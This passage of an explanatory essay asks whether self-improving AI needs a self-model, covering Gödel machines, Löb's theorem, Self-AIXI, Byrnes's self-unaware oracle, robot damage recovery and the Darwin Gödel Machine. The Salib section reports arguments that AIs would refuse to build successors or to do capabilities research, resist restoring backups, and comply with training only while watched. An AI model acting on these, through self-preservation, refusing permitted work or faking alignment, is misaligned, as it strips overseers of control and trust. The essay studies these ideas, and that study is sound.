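| 7 | 2,187 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator counts the solved puzzles, and the modifier changes the line to "depth = 6". The five simulations take 30,530 simulated steps. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, the program uses 305,300 steps to choose its depth. The remaining 694,700 steps are enough for 952 puzzles at depth 6, of which it should solve about 760. At depth 4 it would have solved about 400.

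The simulated versions must skip the stage where the program chooses its depth. Otherwise each would spend its 10,000 steps simulating further versions and never reach a puzzle. The program therefore models only the part of itself that solves puzzles, and the simulations would miss any fault that appears after step 10,000. Self-simulation here amounts to a benchmark the program runs on itself, since an engineer could get the same table by running five edited copies on the practice puzzles.

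With only 100 puzzles and 100,000 steps, the simulations would take more steps than are available. A rougher self-model would still help. The program could simulate only depths 4 and 5, using 32,400 real steps, and find that each extra move triples the steps needed. It would then predict 729 steps per puzzle at depth 6 and 2,187 at depth 7, and choose depth 6. The remaining 67,600 steps would cover 92 puzzles, of which it should solve about 74, compared with 40 at depth 4. This choice relies on the untested assumption that looking further ahead solves more puzzles.

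### Why a complete description is not a complete simulation

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list among the problems embedded agents face that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". A quine seems to do just that, and they use quining themselves in an example where an agent and its environment refer to each other's code. Their point is that an agent that modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and this self-model would be as big as the agent.

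A program can contain its own code, but it cannot fully simulate itself in real time. These two facts are compatible because a program's code is different from what happens when it runs. A hundred-line program can run for days and pass through billions of memory states, none of which are listed in its code.

As Yampolskiy argued, a system's memory can't hold a complete simulation of the system. The simulation would also be too slow. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, after 1,000 real steps the simulation has only reached step 100, so it can't predict what the program will do next. A program can look ahead only if its simulation leaves things out, as the puzzle program's did.

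Demski and Garrabrant make a similar distinction about models of the world. An agent could know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but still work out their consequences only very roughly. Similarly, an agent that has all of its own code may be poor at predicting what it will do.

### The Gödel machine

An agent can sometimes learn what a program will do by proving something about its code instead of simulating it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving system based on this idea. The machine starts with a program that acts in the environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. The axioms can include the initial code because software can contain a program that prints that same software, as a quine does.

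The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher utility than continuing to search. If it finds such a proof in time, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher. Schmidhuber proves that each such rewrite is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding any other rewrite later, so the proof covers those alternatives too.

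The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that making part of the searcher twice as fast is worth the short time the change takes. A Gödel machine's predictions about itself can be as limited as "this will be better than carrying on". Zhang and colleagues show that their self-modifying program becomes a Gödel machine if the evaluator is a proof checker and the modifier is a proof searcher.

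Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber is less worried about Rice's theorem, because it concerns infinite classes of programs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also can't observe everything about itself, because reading its memory changes some of the values there, such as the pointer that tracks its position, although it can sometimes deduce these values from its code.

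In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) consider the Gödel machine impractical, although its inventor, Schmidhuber, is a co-author. Finding suitable rewrites would require either very powerful axioms, which would demand great foresight from the programmers, or a search that would probably take too much computation. The proof would also have to cover all later rewrites. Nobody had built a Gödel machine when they wrote, and later working systems that borrowed the name test their rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving that the rewrites help.

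### Why a system cannot prove its successors trustworthy

Suppose version 12 of a program acts only after proving that an action is safe. It is about to hand control to version 13, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Version 12 can't check all of version 13's future actions in advance, since that would defeat the purpose. It needs a general guarantee that if version 13 proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

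If version 12 and its successor use the same axioms, version 12 would have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows why it can't. For any statement P, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So if version 12 could prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Version 12 could prove that a successor with weaker axioms reasons soundly, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

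Trusting successors without proof is also risky. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that put off a task forever because they always trust a later version to do it. The solutions known in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result.

Zhang and colleagues attribute both the Löbian obstacle and the limit on evaluators to the lack of a faithful self-model. But Löb's theorem and Rice's theorem also apply to systems that have a complete copy of their own code, so a better self-model would not remove either limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

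Self-knowledge can even mislead an agent that reasons by proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more to it. Suppose it proved the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It would then take the $5, and the second half of the sentence would be true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

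### Learned and approximate self-models

The alternative to proof is estimation. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* proposes a framework in which an agent with limited resources models itself, partly so that it can judge what more resources would be worth. The agent needs a model of itself as well as its surroundings because the value of extra computing power depends on how the agent uses it. For example, if the puzzle program had 10,000 steps per puzzle instead of 1,000, it would benefit by being able to look eight moves ahead instead of six. Hibbard also considers it difficult to prove that an AI system will behave ethically, and suggests estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

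#### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 as a mathematical model of an agent that predicts its own actions. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and plans over every possible sequence of future actions. Neither agent could run on a real computer. Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that Self-AIXI learns one model of its environment and another of itself. For each possible action, it predicts the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

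Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug for a reward of 5 or write a testing tool. The tool earns a reward of 10 if the agent later uses it, and nothing otherwise. If the agent's self-model gives a 30 per cent chance that it will use the tool, the expected reward for writing the tool is 3, so the agent should fix the bug. If the chance is 80 per cent, the expected reward is 8, so the agent should write the tool. The right choice depends on a fact about the agent, even though the environment is the same in both cases.

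For Self-AIXI to learn to act as well as AIXI, its self-model must include its actual policy among the possible ones. This requirement is circular because the policy depends on the self-model. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses the problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, and that answer at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kim and Lee object that the original proof for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions. They prove instead that a version that occasionally acts at random eventually performs close to the best possible level, and that it can get as close as desired by acting at random less often.

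*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI models itself separately from its environment and does not represent itself as part of that environment. Self-AIXI improves by learning which actions to take, and it cannot represent an edit to its own code as an event in the world.

#### A universal agent without separate models

Kim and Lee also describe an agent, AIQI, that has no explicit model of its environment or policy. For each available action, AIQI predicts only how much reward it will receive over a fixed number of future steps if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. They prove that AIQI, too, eventually performs close to the best possible level, under a similar assumption about what it can learn to predict. Its predictions depend on the environment and its own later behaviour, but they don't specify what that behaviour will be. An agent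 can therefore perform near-optimally in the long run without a separate self-model, even across a very general class of environments.

AIQI combines everything in one prediction, so it may choose badly when it learns from records that another policy produced, because it predicts how well that other policy would do after each action. AIXI does not have this weakness. A rewritten agent that inherits its predecessor's records could have the same problem as AIQI, since version 13 would be predicting how well version 12 would do. If it had separate models of itself and its environment, it could keep the environment model and relearn only the self-model. Kim and Lee do not discuss rewriting, but their result suggests that a separate self-model could reduce how much a self-improving agent has to relearn. That would help it compete, but would not make the self-model logically necessary.

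#### Rewriting in small steps

Nivel and colleagues built a working system, AERA, that rewrites itself without proofs. It stores knowledge as many small pieces of code, each linking a cause to an effect. They required it to be able to model itself so that it could predict its own reactions and adjust its goals to the time and computing power available. AERA records its own operations, such as which pieces of code it ran and whether their predictions came true. It processes these records like sensory input, so it doesn't need a separate mechanism to learn about itself.

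When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA writes pieces of code based on what it just observed. Each new piece starts with a low reliability rating, so it has little influence until it has made successful predictions. AERA deletes pieces that perform badly, so the surviving code is the best available, but not necessarily the best possible. If the environment is too deceptive, the rewrites may be useless.

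AERA is not allowed to rewrite the code that manages its motivations, because changing it might let the system escape its designers' constraints. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their completeness theorem that only a barrier outside the program can guarantee that a safety rule stays in place, since a self-modifying program of their kind can rewrite any part of its own source.

In two experiments, an AERA system watched two people in an interview and then took either role itself. In the first, which involved moving coloured blocks, the system made no errors after watching for about two and a half minutes. In the second, a conversation about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, it needed about 20 hours of watching to reach the same standard. When an interviewee deliberately gave longer answers than the system had encountered before, it interrupted because it predicted that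 the interview would run over time.

The experiments show that the system could learn these tasks, but neither compared it with a version that kept no records of its own operations, so they do not show what self-modelling contributed. They also did not measure whether the system became better at improving itself, as recursive self-improvement requires.

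## Arguments that a system can improve itself without knowing it is that system

A program can read, simulate and rewrite its own source code even if nothing in it marks the code as its own. The puzzle program would still have chosen depth 6 if its author had told it that the five versions belonged to someone else. A system might therefore need a predictive self-model to improve itself, but not self-locating knowledge. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once proposed building an AI on this basis.

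### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) describes one that learns to predict missing pieces of data from the whole internet, much as language models do. Its world model must give no special status to the oracle, its parts or the consequences of its outputs. An agent that learns by trying actions and receiving rewards doesn't meet this condition, because its model has a separate place for "my actions".

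Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It could learn from the news that this supercomputer hosts an AI project, and it might even read the project's source code. It would not conclude that it is that project, because its model contains nothing that "I" could refer to.

People would have to question such a system indirectly. To find a cure for cancer, they would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. The answer might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, which people would then try together. Byrnes thought self-improvement could work the same way. He imagined holding a giant mirror up to the system and asking it how scientists might improve systems of that type. People could also record the system doing a calculation and feed it the recording, which would improve its predictions about systems of its kind.

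The oracle would still have a self-model in the broad sense, because it has to predict how a modified oracle of its own type would perform to identify which change would help. Byrnes expected this model to be rough. The oracle would lack self-locating knowledge, and it would also lack introspection because it works from evidence that any outsider could have. If the proposal works, a system can help improve itself without knowing which system it is, as long as people make the changes.

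Self-reference can still occur. Once newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has cured cancer, the most likely way to find the next cure may be for scientists in Mexico to ask their oracle. The answer would then depend on the oracle's rough model of itself. To avoid this, Byrnes suggested asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles. But for questions about improving the oracle, this limits the answer to ideas that people could plausibly have found unaided.

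### Whether a predictor would stay unaware of itself

One reader of the proposal objected that a system that affects the world can often predict the world better if it represents itself as doing so. The reader agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a trained system would be one. Byrnes partly agreed. One of his examples was a hypothetical computer that searches all computable prediction rules for the best one, and he accepted that the rule it selects may have a self-concept even if the search procedure has none. The same goes for neural networks, where engineers understand the training procedure much better than the network it produces.

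To learn how its own operations affect the world, a system needs a record of those operations ("I wrote 0 into register X") and information about what followed. Another reader considered removing the information about what followed by scrubbing all traces of the system from its data, but had little hope that this would work. The reader had worked at an advertising-data company that anonymised its customer records to the legal standard, and staff could still narrow a record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to remove the record of operations, by keeping variables about the system's own operation strictly separate from its world model and checking the code to confirm that the two never mix. He did not know how to program this separation, or whether a system built this way could predict well.

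Byrnes's later series *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect self-models to form without anyone designing them in. The series is about the human brain, which he thinks learns largely by prediction. A baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, which helps her predict what she will see next. The same learning process then tries to predict when the concept itself will become active, so she comes to expect cars when she sees a street. Facts about streets would be enough for a passive observer, but they can't predict when a person's car concept will become active because she feels like going for a drive or is worried about the car. To predict that, the learning process has to model what goes on in her own head.

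On this account, any system that learns to predict in general and can act, even if only by directing its own attention, is under pressure to model itself. iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* reaches a similar conclusion more directly, arguing that a brain that predicts its sensory input must model the causes of that input, and that the agent is one of those causes.

A reader of Byrnes's series asked what the brain gains by predicting its own thoughts, since worrying about a car does not make one appear. Another answered that a group of neurons has no way to distinguish signals that start inside the head from those that start outside it, so the learning process tries to predict both. That explains how self-models could arise even without a benefit.

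The later view is compatible with the oracle as long as the oracle never acts. Byrnes had already noted in 2019 that a self-unaware *agent* would start modelling itself at once. This applies to coding agents. Much of what a coding agent reads at any moment is its own earlier commands and notes, so predicting its input largely means predicting itself.

However, pressure to form a self-model does not guarantee a good one. Byrnes says a learning process may fail to capture a pattern even when doing so would help, and he thinks nearly everyone's intuitive model of their own mind is inaccurate in ways they don't notice. People had such models for thousands of years without learning from them that brains contain neurons. A self-model that arises as a by-product of prediction could be similarly unhelpful to an AI trying to redesign itself.

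### What knowing "that is me" adds

In Perry's supermarket example, a shopper believed that someone with a torn sack of sugar was making a mess, and he wanted the mess to stop. Cohen (2008) points out in *Perry* that the shopper nevertheless left his own cart alone and kept walking round the store. When he realised "I am making a mess", his behaviour changed, although he had learned nothing new about the sugar, the sack or the trail. Perry called words like "I" and "now" essential indexicals because no description can replace them in explaining such a change. Perry still defended the idea in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022).

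The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action needs any such first-person thought. In one of their cases, François will be shot unless he ducks under a table. He and Anaïs both believe this and want him to survive. He ducks, while she runs for help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, Ninan and Torre take this as evidence for Perry's view. They argue that François and Anaïs share all the relevant third-person beliefs and desires, so the difference in their actions must come from François's further belief that he himself is François.

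Cappelen and Dever reply that each person has an inventory of available actions. François's includes "François ducks" and Anaïs's does not, so the same beliefs lead them to behave differently. A review of their book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Inessential Indexical*, gives the example of using a fax machine. The person's fingers have to be in the right place, but on this view the person only has to represent where the buttons are, not the fingers or themselves.

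Both sides of this dispute can be right about AI systems, because only some actions require a system to know which system it is. The coding agent can improve Agent 7's scaffold without knowing that it is Agent 7, because any agent with access to the files could make the same edit.

Suppose the agent reads the instruction "Agent 7 must save its notes before the upgrade, because the restart will erase its working memory". Only Agent 7 can save those notes. An agent that doesn't know it is Agent 7 may send Agent 7 a reminder and keep working until the restart erases the notes, making the same mistake as Perry's shopper. Engineers could prevent this with a script that saves the notes whenever an upgrade is due. Like an action inventory, the script would connect a third-person description to the right action without any belief about "me". But someone would have to foresee each situation that needs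 such a script and write it.

A system therefore benefits most from knowing which system it is when it must apply changes to itself in situations that nobody prepared for. Byrnes's oracle doesn't need this knowledge because the scientists know which machine to modify. A general AI that upgraded itself could in principle rely on scripts, but it would need more of them as its work became more varied, and a single belief about which system it is would replace most of them.

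### Natural selection as an improver

Natural selection has no concept of itself and, unlike the oracle, no knowledge of anything else. One of Byrnes's readers offered it as an example of a process that improves its products, and arguably itself, without representing anything. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring, and their genes become more common. The reader added that evolution may have become better at evolving, since multicellular life has changed more and faster than single-celled life did over a comparable period. If so, selection achieved something like recursive self-improvement.

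Byrnes answers by distinguishing two levels of optimisation. At level 1, good actions are at first no more common than chance, but once they have happened, they tend to be repeated. Bacteria under selection work this way. At level 2, good actions are more common than chance from the start, because the system foresees their consequences. The genes in a population reflect which mutations succeeded in the past, but this record contains no information about a mutation that has never occurred, so it is not a predictive self-model.

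Like the coding agent that makes random edits, the example supports the case that self-improvement does not logically require a self-model. It is weaker as a model for AI, partly because evolution is not a single system that changes itself. The lineage improved as the environment tested its members, without any bacterium improving its own design.

Selection is also slow. If one edit in a thousand helps, an agent that picks edits at random needs an average of a thousand tests to find one. At five cents a test, that costs $50, so a self-model is hardly worth having. If each test means training a new model for a week, the search takes about 19 years. A self-model that raised the success rate to one in ten would cut this to ten weeks.

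### Whether sustained improvement needs metacognition

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that agents must be able to evaluate and adapt how they learn if they are to keep improving across many kinds of task, and that a good search procedure is not enough. Their example is an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows that she has endurance but lacks agility, and that she learned her last sport best by mastering the basics first. She uses this to plan her training. She then tracks how many of her passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

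They divide this ability into three components:

- *Metacognitive knowledge* covers the agent's own abilities, the demands of different tasks and the merits of different ways of learning.
- *Metacognitive planning* determines what to learn next and how to learn it.
- *Metacognitive evaluation* tracks progress and assesses whether the plan worked, so that the next plan can be better.

Every self-improving system involves these functions, but in most systems a fixed program written by people performs them. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. They call it intrinsic when the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning, even if people programmed it to do so.

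Liu and van der Schaar describe two situations in which a fixed, human-designed loop breaks down. The first is a change of domain. A loop that trains a model on its own correct answers works for reasoning problems, where a program can check the answers, but it is little use for learning fine motor skills. The second is a mismatch between the loop and the agent's growing abilities. They cite work by Song and colleagues on loops in which a model assesses its own answers. These loops become less effective when the model's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to check them.

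Both problems are real, but they are problems with loops that never change, whether inside or outside the agent. A second AI system could watch the agent, notice when its training method no longer suits it, and choose another. Only the second system would need a model of the agent. Liu and van der Schaar object that outside mechanisms are cut off from the agent's own learning experience. That is true of a program that runs on a schedule, but it need not be true of a second system with access to the agent's full records.

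#### Three systems with increasing control over their learning

Liu and van der Schaar support their position with three existing systems. In STaR, a method from 2022, a language model starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of problems that have answers but no worked solutions. It tries the problems, and its developers' program trains it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The program can also give the model the right answer as a hint and have it produce reasoning that leads to that answer. The model never assesses its abilities or progress, but it still gets better at reasoning, so weak self-improvement does not require metacognition in the agent.

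Voyager is a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. It writes each new skill as a small program, stores it in a library and uses the record of what it can already do to choose its next task. It learned more than versions that were given their tasks, including one that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But Voyager applies the same cycle of exploration and practice to everything and never changes how it learns.

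Generative Agents are simulated characters in a game world like that of The Sims. Each character keeps an evolving description of its own identity, motives and relationships. From time to time, it reflects on its recent experiences and may record, for example, that it has become interested in academic research. Its later plans take this into account.

From these cases, Liu and van der Schaar infer that agents with more control over their learning make more sustained progress, especially in the variety of what they learn to do. They acknowledge that only systematic studies could establish this. The three systems differ in their tasks and methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of metacognition. Generative Agents were not built to get better at solving problems. The comparison within Voyager is the most informative, but it concerns only the choice of tasks. None of this evidence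 bears on self-locating knowledge either, since Voyager's skill library would work equally well if it were labeled "skills of Agent 7".

There are also reasons not to leave all the metacognition to the agent. Liu and van der Schaar note that language models are unreliable judges of whether they can do a task and are sometimes confused about which tools they have. An agent in sole charge of its learning could also get stuck in an unproductive loop. Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing the work. For example, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or they could hand over control gradually as the agent proves itself. The argument for metacognition is therefore that it lets a system compete without needing too much human attention. This argument does not come close to proving the introspection threshold that Zhang and colleagues conjectured.

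#### A self as something to maintain

A bolder argument is that robust agency requires a self, because thinking takes time and resources and the world is often hostile. An agent can lose everything by thinking too little at the wrong moment, but it doesn't have time to think about everything. Something has to bear these downsides and weigh them against the benefits. An AI that keeps adjusting its own weights also needs something fixed to keep the adjustments consistent with one another, or it will stop working as a coherent system. On this view, a self is whatever the system actively maintains against disturbance, much as a bacterium keeps its internal concentration of ions steady.

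This argument does not establish that a general AI needs a self-model, because a system may have a self in this sense without one. A bacterium, for example, maintains itself without representing itself. Engineers can also do the maintenance, by keeping backups and retesting old skills after each change. The argument is openly speculative, and even if it is right, narrow systems such as the Go program AlphaGo may need no self. It also leaves open how a general AI would maintain one.

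### Reasons for an AI not to build its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a reason to think that a self could hinder self-improvement, not just be unnecessary for it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI would be dangerous to people, because its goals might differ from theirs and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Salib observes that a stronger successor would threaten the AI that built it in the same way.

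His example is an AI trained to make paper clips, AI1, which is considering whether to build a more capable AI2. If AI1 copies its own reward rule into AI2, and that rule credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, AI1 will have created a stronger competitor for the world's steel. It could avoid this by having both systems share one reward, or by retraining itself into AI2 so that there is only ever one system.

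Even then, AI2 may end up with different goals, because systems often learn to pursue something that only correlated with reward in training. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to one with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, AI1 might have come to value bending metal into clips, while AI2 might come to value casting them. AI1 can't just copy its real goals into AI2, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

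Salib is concerned with whether AI1's goals survive in AI2, and sets aside whether AI2 "is" AI1. An AI that was certain its successor shared its goals might gladly accept replacement. But he expects many AIs to have goals that refer to themselves, such as "maximise the metal that AI1 bends", because training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what happens in the world. Even an exact copy is a rival to an AI with such a goal, so a self would hinder improvement most in this case, and the effect would depend heavily on which copies the AI counts as itself.

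#### Why Salib expects a pause

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on whether it first learns to improve itself, to recognise the risk, or to align a successor (give it the intended goals), and on the order in which the other two abilities follow. If it can align successors before it can improve itself, it has no reason to wait. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks the most likely is risk recognition, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can follow the argument that a stronger AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

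The ranking relies on Salib's claim that an agent must be aware of its goals to improve itself intentionally, because otherwise it would not know what to get better at. Salib argues that the same awareness is enough for the agent to see the danger of improving itself, so a system that could do it would already have a reason not to.

The coding agent is an obvious exception, since its benchmark defines what counts as better. Salib concedes in a footnote that people might use tools without such awareness to improve AI, and he considers this a serious danger. But he counts it as self-improvement only when a system acts rationally on its own goals. He also sets aside improvement through outside selection, which he considers possible but less reliable. His conclusion therefore applies to AIs that choose to improve for their own reasons, and not to Byrnes's oracle, STaR or natural selection.

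#### Replies

Critics of the argument point to improvements that seem to put no goals at risk, such as faster processors, more memory or a better world model. An AI could also make changes in small steps, test each one and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib accepts that improving hardware is relatively safe, but doubts that it is entirely safe. A human mind running at enormous speed, for example, would face such different circumstances that it might come to want different things. A successor whose goals had changed would also have a reason to resist having the backup restored.

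*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* agrees with Salib and is written partly for future AI systems. It argues that a model that helps build the next one is not improving itself, because the company will discard it as soon as the replacement is ready. One reader disagreed, arguing that the methods that produced an AI have already been shown to work for systems like it, so the AI could use them to make successors that closely resemble itself. This careful approach would be slower, but an AI a few months ahead of its rivals might have enough time.

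Another reader recalled a tabletop exercise in which the AIs, all misaligned, declined to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the result. People play the AIs in such exercises, so this shows that the reasoning appeals to people who imagine being an AI, but it is not evidence of what AI systems would do.

Competition is a more serious problem for Salib, because an AI may reason that if it refuses, another company's AI will do the work anyway. Salib hopes that AIs could coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code. But developers can train refusals out of their models, although a model that recognises it is being trained may learn to comply only during training. And if 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the hundredth will build it, either because it doesn't care what the successor wants or because it wrongly expects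 the successor to share its goals.

Developers do not expect a pause. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic predicts in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI systems may soon be able to design, build and train more capable ones on their own. Salib's prediction depends on the AIs having a say. Companies currently decide what their models work on, and a coding agent told to speed up a program is unlikely to ask whether the program will be used to train its replacement.

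## Experiments with robots and coding agents that model themselves or do not

To test whether a self-model helps a system compete, the ideal experiment would compare two otherwise identical systems on the same budget, only one of which has a self-model. Research on damaged robots comes closest, because engineers can break a robot's leg and count how many movements the robot needs before it walks again.

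### A robot that works out its own body

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to work out the layout of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it followed this cycle:

1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. Its software generates 15 candidate models of the body, each a simple physics simulation, and adjusts them to fit the recordings.
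3. The software looks for the movement on which the candidates disagree most. The robot makes that movement, and the cycle repeats.
4. After 16 movements, the software takes the most accurate model and searches inside it for a way of walking forward, which the robot then tries.

If the sensor readings stop matching the model, for instance because part of a leg has broken off, the cycle starts again. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) contrasts this approach with learning motor commands directly, which can be slow. One such method from 2001 took 80 minutes on a four-legged robot.

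Bongard and his colleagues compared their method with two versions that made only random movements. Each version had 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations per run, with 30 runs before the damage and 30 after.

| | Random movements, modelling at the end | Random movements, modelling after each one | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct body layout | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
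| Average error of the body model | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

All three versions build a self-model, so these numbers show only that well-chosen movements produce a better one. A simpler comparison gives evidence that a self-model is better than none. The researchers used the best model from the 30 runs to design 30 gaits, which generally moved the real robot forward, while 30 random gaits did not. But random movement is easy to beat, and the researchers did not test a version that learned by physical trial and error, which they estimated would take hundreds or thousands of tests.

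The experiment does show an advantage of modelling the body itself. The software fitted its models only to tilt readings, yet they could predict how far a gait would carry the robot, which a network trained only to predict tilt could not have done. The designers also helped the software considerably by limiting it to flat arrangements of eight limbs and, after the damage, to changes in the limbs' sizes.

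### A robot that recovers without a diagnosis

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that doesn't try to find out what has broken. It uses a map that the researchers made in advance by simulating millions of ways of walking. The map groups gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground, and stores the fastest simulated gait and its predicted speed for each of about 13,000 such patterns.

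When the robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map, measures its speed with a camera and updates the predictions for similar gaits. If a leg is missing, a gait that relies on that leg fails, and the robot lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on it. The robot stops searching once a gait's measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the best speed that the map still predicts.

With one leg missing, the robot walked at about 0.04 metres per second using a standard hand-designed gait, and at a median of 0.21 using the gaits it found. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.05 and 0.17. Across four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. A robot arm using the same method recovered from each of 14 kinds of damage in under two minutes.

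The robot recovers without diagnosing the damage, but it has a self-model in the broad sense, since the map predicts how fast the robot will move with a given gait. The map's initial predictions come from a simulation of the intact body. Cully and colleagues count both the simulator and the updated predictions as predictive models, and they note that a robot could discover its simulator automatically, as Bongard's did.

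Cully and colleagues also tested the robot without the map. It had to search directly among the 36 numbers that define a gait and found no gait that worked. This is close to an experiment that removes a self-model. However, the map also reduces the search from 36 dimensions to six, which they consider its key contribution, so the test does not show how much the predicted speeds helped.

The main difference between the two robots is therefore that Bongard's models its body and predicts how it would move, while Cully's predicts only how well each gait works. Cully's model was enough for quick recovery, but it depends on the damaged robot still resembling the intact one. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which modelling the body takes more data but can cope with very large changes. A body model can also help a robot sense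 its own position, unlike a method that only adjusts the controls.

### Newer robot self-models

Recent work has made learned self-models more accurate and less dependent on controlled laboratory conditions. An earlier method learned a robot's shape from camera images but needed a plain white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests this method on noisy and cluttered images, and adds steps that clean up each image and separate the robot from the background.

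Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, fitted a geometric model to a real arm with six joints, using images, joint readings and a few measured positions of the arm's tip. The model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the arm's standard model, even after calibration. Both are self-models, so the result shows the benefit of learning the body as it actually is. Chen and Tan also warn that a model can reproduce images well and still have the geometry wrong.

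A robot that learns its shape from a camera must first identify which body in the picture is its own, which is a basic form of self-locating knowledge. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses this problem in scenes with people and other robots. A humanoid robot compares its 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing with the shape of each visible body, picks the body that matches, and learns its self-model from images of that body alone. Coding agents don't face this problem because engineers tell them which files to edit.

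*Know Your Body* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep a self-model in a separate component. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, controls a robot using a body model that it can query and revise. The system stores facts about the body, the current situation and past experience separately. If it corrects its estimate of a finger's length, it can reinterpret an earlier failed grasp without changing the record that the grasp failed. If the robot changes its grip on a tool, the system discards the old grip and keeps what it learned about the finger.

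People can also supply some of a robot's self-knowledge. The system in *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) uses a damaged robot's recent motion and a written description of the damage to predict how the robot will move.

All of these self-models describe a body or its movements, not how the robot learns, so the robot could not work out from even a perfect one how to get better at improving itself.

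### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent can edit the tools it uses to make edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that, unlike the original Gödel machine, tests its rewrites on benchmarks. It starts with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. The model's weights never change. Each round works like this:

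1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark problems and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the top performers go on to a total of 200.
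5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The figures in step 4 are for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised it from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included a tool for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best.

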